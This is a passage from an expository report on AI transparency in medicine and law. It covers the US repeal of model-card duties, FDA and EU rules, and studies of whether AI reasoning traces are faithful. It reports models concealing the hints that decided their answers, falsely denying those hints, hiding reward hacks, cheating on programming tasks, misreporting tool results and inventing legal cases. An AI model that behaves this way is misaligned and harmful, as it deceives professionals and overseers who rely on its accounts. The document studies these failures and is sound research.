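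ONC proposed to remove both duties on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the deadline. The new proposal, HTI-5, appeared in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025). ONC pointed out that President Trump had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety and had told agencies to review rules connected with it. It also gave four reasons of its own:

- Most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information during care.
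- The expected benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies that made similar tools did not have to meet the same requirements.
- The requirements were a burden that held back innovation.

ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It cited no software logs or user surveys, so its statement does not show that nobody used the cards. The claim that clinicians lacked the time came from an April 2025 letter by an association of record-software developers, whose members had to produce the cards. The cards had then been compulsory for less than four months. The association may still have been right, since a doctor with a full ward has little reason to read about training data.

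The second reason concerns ONC's forecast, when it issued HTI-1, that hospitals would compare sepsis models and choose more sensitive ones, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025, ONC had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI. But hospitals can hardly be expected to compare products, replace one and measure the results within a year. ONC had good grounds to call the benefit unproven, but not to conclude, as it did, that its assumption about the value of the information "was incorrect".

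The complaint about unequal treatment is more persuasive, because a record company had to document a model while a competitor outside the programme could sell a similar one without doing so. Extending the duty to everyone would also have removed the inequality, but ONC said it lacked the legal authority to do that.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to the proposal in February 2026. His office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in the software they bought. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because the companies treated this as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. These answers show that hospitals lacked information about the tools,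 but not whether model cards later provided it, since the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory.

The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But the respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, and they may not use the information they call important. A stronger argument in the letter is that federal anti-discrimination law already requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, which would be harder for hospitals to do without the cards.

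Bonta conceded that some providers might find the cards hard to use, but argued that ONC should improve them instead of dropping them. He also warned that developers could fill them with inadequate or misleading claims. A standard form makes claims easier to compare, but somebody still has to check them. In 2024 Texas settled with a healthcare AI company it had accused of making false claims about its products.

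ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. The rule completely removes the source attributes and the risk-management duties, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). It was due for official publication on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the effective date as 28 December, so the old duties formally remain in force until then.

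The final rule was much milder than the proposal in other respects. ONC had planned to abolish 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It cut 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) also reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, and it kept basic privacy and security requirements that it had proposed to drop. ONC still went ahead with removing model cards, although a large majority of the public comments on that point opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic.

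According to the same account, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. It also said that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal anti-discrimination rule. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy, govern and monitor software. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get it.

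### Software whose basis a professional can review

ONC refers to the FDA, but the FDA does not review all clinical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out the software that marks haemorrhages on head scans. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and it must be intended to support a professional's decisions. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

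In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA explains how developers can meet this criterion. They should state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should also list the information it needs, describe in plain language how it works and the data it is based on, and summarise the studies that tested it. Most of this would fit on a model card. The FDA also wants professionals to see the relevant facts about each patient and to know when some of the data are missing or unusual, which no general document could provide.

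Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the professional has too little time to review the basis for its output before acting. The earlier 2022 guidance gave a sepsis or stroke alarm as an example of software that remains a device. The invented predictor would therefore probably need FDA review, however good its card. But a program that matches a patient's record to published guidelines and suggests a blood pressure drug could qualify, since a doctor has time to read the guideline and check the match.

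The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the earlier version about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor who sees only one option can accept it without having to choose among alternatives.

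Whether a language model could meet the fourth criterion depends on what counts as the basis of a recommendation. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic, quotes the relevant guideline and lists the patient's allergies and kidney results. If the basis is the medical evidence, the doctor can review it by reading the guideline, checking the results against the record and deciding whether the recommendation follows. She would still need to notice if the model had left out a relevant test or a newer guideline.

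If the basis means whatever caused the model to choose that antibiotic, she cannot review it. Nobody can yet fully trace how a large language model arrives at an answer, and its written explanation may not describe the actual process. The statute's wording fits the first reading better, because it concerns the professional's ability to judge the recommendation. However, the FDA asks for a description of the method and the data, which suggests that evidence alone is not enough.

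A tool built for a narrow task, with a fixed set of guidelines and published test results, could plausibly satisfy both demands. This would be much harder for a general chatbot. Users can ask it almost anything, so its developer cannot easily define the intended patients or test every use. The major developers also disclose little about their training data.

The FDA's exemption and ONC's repeal rest on conflicting views of what clinicians can do. The exemption assumes that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. ONC removed the model cards partly because it believed that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. If ONC is right, some software escapes FDA review because of a check that clinicians seldom carry out. The two views conflict only partly, because a doctor may be able to check a guideline and a patient's allergies without understanding training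 data, but she would then judge the recommendation without knowing how well the tool performs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers more professions than the American rules. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems used in decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

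The instructions must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the circumstances that could make it unsafe. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people and the data used to train and test it. These requirements overlap heavily with the American source attributes. Article 13 goes further by requiring the system itself to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe the human oversight arrangements that Article 14 requires and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the system's logs.

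Phrases such as "where appropriate" let the provider judge how much to disclose about data and groups. The provider also owes these duties to the organisation, so under Article 13 a benefits agency could receive full instructions that its caseworkers never see. HTI-1, by contrast, required a description that the software's users could reach from their own screens. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this gap by requiring deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker might then learn about the system in a training session rather than from the document.

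### Whether the documents change decisions

Even a complete and accurate card gives averages. At the community hospital in the sepsis example, staff receive 114 alerts for every 1,000 patients, and 16 of them are right. The card is the same for all 114 patients, so a doctor cannot use it to tell whether a particular alert is one of the 16. If she ignored every alert because of the card, she would be right 98 times and would miss 16 people with sepsis.

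Results for groups of patients make the card more relevant to an individual patient. If the card shows that the tool raises false alarms more often in patients with kidney disease, a doctor treating such a patient can look for another explanation of the abnormal blood tests. The card can help her judge how sceptical to be of the alarm at the start, but she still has to examine the patient, because people with kidney disease also get sepsis.

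Averages are much more useful for decisions about the system as a whole. Suppose the hospital's purchasing team compares the predictor with a rival that detects as many septic patients but raises false alarms for 5 per cent of the others instead of 10. Choosing the rival would cut false alarms from 98 to 49 per 1,000 patients without requiring doctors to read anything. An empty entry on a card could also be informative. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently, and a card that made this plain might have prompted some of them to test it first. The commenters who named purchasing and governance teams as the main readers therefore had a good argument, but ONC objected that no published evidence showed administrators using the cards either.

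Experiments on professionals offer only indirect evidence about such documents. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians reasoned better when they saw both ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer. Only the accuracy figure resembles an entry on a model card. If general figures help little with individual cases, the traffic-light rating probably contributed more to the improvement.

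General figures can also do harm once they are out of date. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent in the heart-sound experiment may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the failing AI. They had no group that saw a lower figure or no figure, so they could not test this. Neither experiment compared professionals with and without a full model card.

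Records of how a system performs in use can reveal what its card leaves out. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a pilot in six US states in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, will approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians had reviewed the rest. Of every 100 requests, clinicians therefore approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. Their review changed many outcomes, though the AI was not necessarily wrong about all 22, since it may have passed on doubtful requests for a person to decide. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

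## Whether an AI's account of its own answer is accurate

A model card gives the same information for every patient or client. Many systems also offer an explanation of the individual answer, such as the inputs that mattered most or the reasoning behind it. How far a doctor or lawyer can rely on that explanation depends largely on how it was produced.

### What a professional may see beside an answer

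| What the professional sees | Where it comes from | What they can check without trusting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | A calculation that estimates how much each word, pixel or test result affected the output | Whether the inputs themselves are right |
| Confidence score | A probability the system calculates, or a figure a language model writes in its answer | Nothing from one answer, though an organisation can compare many scores with results |
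| Reasoning trace | Text a language model writes while working towards an answer | The facts, arithmetic and logic in the text |
| Summary of a trace | A shorter version, usually by a language model | The claims that the summary keeps |
| Cited sources | Titles the model produces from memory, or documents a search program gives it | Whether each source exists and supports the claim |
| Log of searches and tool calls | A record kept by the software that runs the tools | What the system searched for or ran, and what came back |

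LIME and SHAP, two common methods for highlighting inputs, don't need access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the output among the inputs by averaging what each one adds in different combinations. Suppose a sepsis tool gives a patient a score of 10 without a fever or a lactate result (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). The score is 20 with the fever alone, 30 with the lactate result alone and 60 with both. The fever adds 10 points alone and 30 on top of the lactate result, so SHAP assigns it the average, 20. The lactate result adds 20 points alone and 40 on top of the fever, so its share is 30.

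The doctor would then see that the lactate result mattered most, but not why. The tool might have responded to the high value, or merely to the fact that a colleague was worried enough to order the test. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) make the general criticism that both methods show which inputs influenced a prediction but not what the model has learned to associate with them.

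A confidence score is well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 answers marked "90 per cent" are right. A hospital can test this on past cases, but a doctor cannot test it on a single patient. A percentage that a language model writes into its answer needs the same test, because the model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer.

Reasoning traces look more informative, but few professionals could read them in full. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that wrote more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on an average mathematics question. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT often summarise the trace or hide parts of it. A summary is easier to read, but it can leave out a step that contained a mistake.

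### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer and the explanation. In the most common test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

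In an early test, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option in every worked example was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for the wrong answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) that reviews this research.

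Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before every answer, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Someone who read the whole trace would therefore usually not have learned that the hint had determined the answer.

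These percentages depend heavily on the test, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is. In another 2025 experiment, by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning, did so only 7 per cent of the time. Such training may help. Some explanations are false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

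Afolabi and colleagues ran the test in medicine, giving three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and adding a line stating that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when that option was wrong.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
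| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as information from someone who knew the answer. That could excuse the wrong answers, but not an explanation that gives only medical reasons for them. The researchers used a keyword search to find mentions of the hint, which may have missed subtle ones. They also repeated the older trick of always putting the right answer in position B. It had almost no effect, so newer models may no longer have that weakness.

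All three models date from 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models, including large 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The hints were also more realistic. They were signs of what the user would like to hear, which an AI agent may pick up when it reads emails, notes and search results.

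In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. It also received evidence of the user's political views, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which it had to infer them. This evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Another language model then judged whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the trace contained a stated intention to tailor the answer to it.

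All 15 models stated an intention to tailor their answer to the user's preference less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated this intention less often when they had to infer the preference. Yet the answers followed the preference in 43 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on how the models received it. If half of a model's answers followed the preference and the trace recorded this for 40 per cent of them, 30 per cent of all its answers would be tailored with no record of it.

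As a remedy, Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute relevant information to its source. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven of the 15 models, but in one model family it did so mainly because the traces disclosed less about preferences in the user's message. They also told the models that someone would monitor their reasoning, which did not reliably help either.

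The questions in this experiment concerned opinions and attitudes, so the results may not carry over to a diagnosis. A second judging model confirmed the main pattern but found stated intentions more often in all 15 models, so the exact rates are uncertain. The findings seem more relevant to legal work, which often involves judgement. An AI research assistant with access to a client's emails could write an optimistic memo because the client hopes to win, but give only legal reasons in the trace.

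Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. A trace that leaves out the hint may still describe other steps that contributed to the answer. The tests can also miss unfaithfulness, because a trace that mentions the hint may be unfaithful in other ways that the researchers don't check.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

In another test, researchers cut a model's written reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword a step, then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the altered step probably did not matter much. Lanham and colleagues introduced these methods in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model explaining why the square root of 144 is 12 still answered 12 after researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12".

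If researchers delete a step from a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes, either result is hard to interpret. The model may be able to reach the same answer in several ways, so deleting a step it really used might change nothing. If the answer does change, that may be because the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written, which can make its behaviour unpredictable.

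Afolabi and colleagues used a variant of this test. For each reasoning step, they had the models quote the part of the exam question that supported it. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps, and the researchers concluded that the models had often reached their answers in some way other than the reasoning they gave.

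This evidence is weaker than it looks because an exam case usually contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis. A doctor would probably still diagnose meningitis if someone covered up the fever but left the stiff neck and the rash. The researchers also stress that blanking out a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong. But each model had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so the rate of corrections is based on very few cases. Overall accuracy fell slightly when passages were blanked out, as one would expect if the passages were of some use.

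In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in a model's reasoning without editing the text. They stopped the model after each step, let it finish 50 times from that point, and calculated the share of runs that reached the same final answer as the original trace. A step's importance is the share after that step minus the share before it.

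In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally useful but had different effects on the probability of its final answer. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which did not change the probability. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent, giving the step an importance of 0.42.

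Other language models identified the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. Extra training helped much more with traces that ended in a wrong answer than with those that ended in a right one. Du and colleagues mostly studied small models on mathematics problems and did not test human readers. A doctor reading a trace about a patient might do better because she knows the subject, but she has no obvious way to tell which steps affected the answer.

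The model may also write its trace after it has largely settled on an answer. When the smallest model in this study reasoned at length, 61 per cent of its traces were likely to end in the correct answer from the first step onwards. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), cited in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a hint, and did so as well as a language model that read the entire trace.

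Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer directly with the computation that produced it. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model looked up the approximate sum of two numbers of about that size, while another worked with the digits. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup. In another case, Claude received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a step-by-step derivation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate value that fitted.

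Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make the model less open. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) includes an extract from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run of this kind, which tracked reward hacks, or tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In that run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

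### Reading a trace as evidence

A doctor or lawyer should therefore read a trace as evidence about how the model reached its answer, not as a record of it. Suppose a model advises against a blood thinner for an elderly woman with an irregular heartbeat, and its trace cites her recent falls. The patient's record also contains a letter from a senior colleague who says he dislikes blood thinners for people over 80. The doctor can check whether the patient fell and whether the falls justify the advice, but she cannot conclude from the trace that the letter had no influence. To find out more, she could remove the letter and ask again several times, since answers vary between attempts.

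Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on models that write out their reasoning. They found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning shows how the model works. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI and three of 13 on law and finance. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It identified no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

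Defenders of traces reply that even unfaithful ones reveal many errors. In an example from *When the Chain Breaks*, someone asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace puts the launch in 1992 instead of 1990, so the answer of 33 years is two years short. A reader who saw only "33" would have to work out the answer again, but a reader of the trace can find the error by looking up one date, whether or not the sentence about 1992 caused the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, treat validity (whether the steps are sound) and faithfulness as separate things to test. The reader in the Hubble example is checking validity.

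A medical AI model might recognise a case because it resembles one in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. That explanation wouldn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor could still use it to check the diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. Barez and colleagues accept this, but warn that an explanation like this could lead doctors to trust the model too much and could hide errors that only the model's real process would reveal.

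Traces may also be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. Du and colleagues found that on the hardest mathematics problems almost every trace contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while many traces on easier problems contained none. In 2025, Baker and colleagues read models' traces and found that the models were cheating on programming tasks. These findings suggest that a trace is more informative for a complicated contract dispute than for a routine question, though nobody has shown this for legal or medical work.

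The reply is convincing for errors in the text. If a trace contains a wrong date or a misread blood test, the professional has a good reason to check the answer. The answer may still be right, because models sometimes make a mistake in the trace and then continue as if they had not. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. A trace without visible mistakes is weaker evidence, because something missing from the trace may have influenced the answer.

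Some people object that human experts also give reasons other than their real ones, so it is unfair to demand more of a machine. Barez and colleagues give three answers. People can cross-examine an expert and compare what she says with documents. Training can push a model to keep its aims out of its written reasoning, which does not normally happen to people. Researchers may inspect a model's internals, whereas inspecting a person's thoughts would be legally and morally unacceptable. The first answer is the weakest, since a professional can also question a model and check its claims. In practice, a lawyer would treat both much the same way, by looking for evidence that does not depend on the speaker.

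### Sources and logs

Cited sources provide such evidence. A lawyer can look up a case, confirm that it exists, read the relevant passage and check whether a later court overruled it. As with checking the guideline behind a drug recommendation, this does not require knowing how the model reached its conclusion. However, checking citations does not reveal what the answer omits, such as a decision that supports the opposite conclusion.

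A log of searches and tool calls can help check an AI's account of how it reached an answer. Suppose an assistant writes that it searched a case-law database and found no contrary decisions. The log might show that it searched only one year, or that the database returned an error. The software that ran the search has to keep this log, because the model's own description could be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, invent tools that do not exist or conceal failures in their reports. Even a complete log does not show how the model used what it found, and a document it retrieved may have had no effect on the answer.

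These checks help only if someone carries them out. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that users take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were. He could have checked independently of the model by searching an ordinary legal database.

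Lawyers have continued to make the same mistake. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI tools to check it for errors, but had not read the final text before filing it. Checking one model's output with another is quicker than reading the cases, but the lawyer is still relying on a model.

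The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases, many involving people who represented themselves. The count does not measure how often lawyers file invented citations, or how often they find and remove them in time, because it includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about.

### What developers ask of their models

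Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, includes standards for how Claude explains itself. Claude may explore ideas before it answers, but this reasoning should be "reflective of the true reasoning underlying Claude's behavior". The constitution also says that Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence supports and, because it works so fast, take active steps to make its work easy for people to oversee.

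OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models in its 2025 versions to express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. For problems that need careful reasoning or calculation, it recommends setting out the steps before the answer, partly so that users can check the work. These steps differ from the model's reasoning trace, which ChatGPT users often see only in summary. The steps help users check whether the answer is right, but reveal less about how the model reached it.

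These documents describe the companies' aims and do not measure whether the models comply. The hint tests on Claude described above used models released before the constitution, so they cannot show whether it has made Claude's reasoning more faithful. A lawyer cannot easily judge this from her own work either, because she rarely knows what influenced an answer. But she can see at once whether a memo gives a page number for each quotation and lists the databases the assistant searched.

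## What seeing the AI's reasoning does to professional judgement

An explanation may help its reader decide better or mislead her, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers test this by comparing people who see only an AI's answer with people who also see reasons for it. Seeing reasons usually makes people agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. Some kinds of explanation have also helped people catch the AI's errors.

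### Knowledge that the AI lacks

Professionals often have information that an AI system lacks. A manager who has interviewed a candidate, for example, has an impression of her that is not in her CV. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after they read an AI's reasoning.

The researchers recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula combining the three determined the right decision. Fit mattered most, and one point for fit counted as much as one and a half points for education. Participants had to work out the pattern from ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw the fit rating. For the next 20, the researchers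 showed participants the fit rating and told them that the AI did not have it.

Participants gave their own answer on each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer and received no feedback along the way. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking before the recommendation appeared. A second group also read one line of argument leading to the recommendation, and a third group read three.

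| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, first 20 candidates | Agreement with AI, next 20 | Rise in accuracy between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra fact, following the AI less and getting more answers right. But the groups that read the AI's reasoning gained significantly less from the fact, although they had already committed to an answer and knew what the AI was missing. Brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening the text would probably not solve the problem.

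The effect was small. Over 20 candidates, the difference in agreement comes to less than one decision and the lost accuracy to about half a decision. Some of that apparent loss may reflect a higher starting score. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning slightly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, because the AI's judgements were then more accurate than theirs. This left the group that saw the reasoning with less room to improve.

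The participants were not professionals, and they received their private knowledge as a number on a screen. A real manager's impression of a candidate is vaguer, and she might give it up more easily. Chen and colleagues think expertise could make people either more confident in what they know or more impressed by reasoning in the jargon of their own field.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

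*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment, tested how AI's written reasons affect people screening real applications. It used 48 proposals from the 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The 228 screeners decided which proposals should go on to the next round. Seventy-two counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

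Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without AI help. When GPT-4 recommended failure on an objective criterion, one that facts can settle, the rationale made no difference. On subjective criteria, screeners followed GPT-4 12 points more often if it gave a rationale, and experts were swayed as much as everyone else. A likely reason is that screeners can check a fact in the application but can compare an opinion only with their own.

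Greater deference is a problem only if the advice is bad, so a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), examined the quality of 3,002 decisions. Screeners given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than unaided screeners, but the rationales brought no further improvement.

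According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version is less favourable to rationales. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, because screeners who read the rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept. The versions differ on whether AI with a rationale leads to better decisions than no AI, but none finds that adding a rationale improves on the recommendation alone. The panel is an imperfect standard, since experts' views of a new idea are also partly opinion.

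Lane and colleagues also tracked the screeners' mouse movements. When GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more overrode it more often, especially if they had a rationale to read. Close reading may have exposed weak arguments, but it is just as possible that screeners who already disagreed looked for reasons to support their view.

### Which mistakes readers find

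Readers checking a piece of reasoning find some kinds of mistakes much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one example of an AI judging whether someone's conduct was morally acceptable. Each example had a picture, a short text, the AI's reasoning and its verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step or inserting a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers then asked whether the reasoning contained an error and how far the worker agreed with the verdict, on a scale from 1 to 7.

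| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did (4.08 against 4.21), while those who noticed one agreed much less (3.30). Readers are worst at finding missing steps, which may also be the fault they meet most often, since it was the most common one when Park and colleagues examined unaltered text from six models.

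Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case they had not really failed. They were also members of the public judging moral questions. A cardiologist knows which test results a discussion of chest pain should mention, so she might notice a gap that a lay reader would miss. We can't tell from the study whether she would, and at work she would not have a researcher asking her whether the text contained an error.

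Layout also affects what readers find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, and presented its solutions in six formats. They put a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through university classes, looked for the errors and later named the format they liked best.

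| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on sound reasoning | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

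The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating mistakes and for critical evaluation, but it caused the most false alarms. A company that chose a format based on users' preferences could easily pick one that works poorly for checking errors.

With 50 participants, the false-alarm rates are imprecise, and the gap between 7.7 and 19.2 per cent represents a handful of answers. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 per cent in finding the faulty step is less likely to be due to chance. None of the inserted errors was a missing step, so the good result for plain reasoning does not conflict with what Park and colleagues found.

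### When an answer is cheap to check

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reviewed experiments in which explanations had done little to reduce overreliance on AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations still made worse decisions than they would have made without the AI. The researchers suggested that people accept an answer despite visible reasons to doubt it because they mostly think quickly and use shortcuts, and an explanation does not interrupt this habit.

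In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a different account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes Vasconcelos's reading of an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. She found it unsurprising that people accepted the answer, because checking the explanation took as much work as reading the passage. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when following it is easier than doing the task.

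Suppose a lawyer uses an AI to summarise contracts. One summary in 20 contains a serious error, and each error she misses takes her two hours to fix. Checking a summary takes ten minutes and always finds the error. A check therefore saves her six minutes on average, less than the ten it takes, so she has a reason to skip it. If the AI gives a clause number for every statement and the check takes only two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. But if the AI's fluent reasoning leads her to believe that only one summary in 100 is wrong, she will expect a check to save just over a minute and will skip even the two-minute one. The client may also bear most of the loss from a missed error, which would give her even less reason to check.

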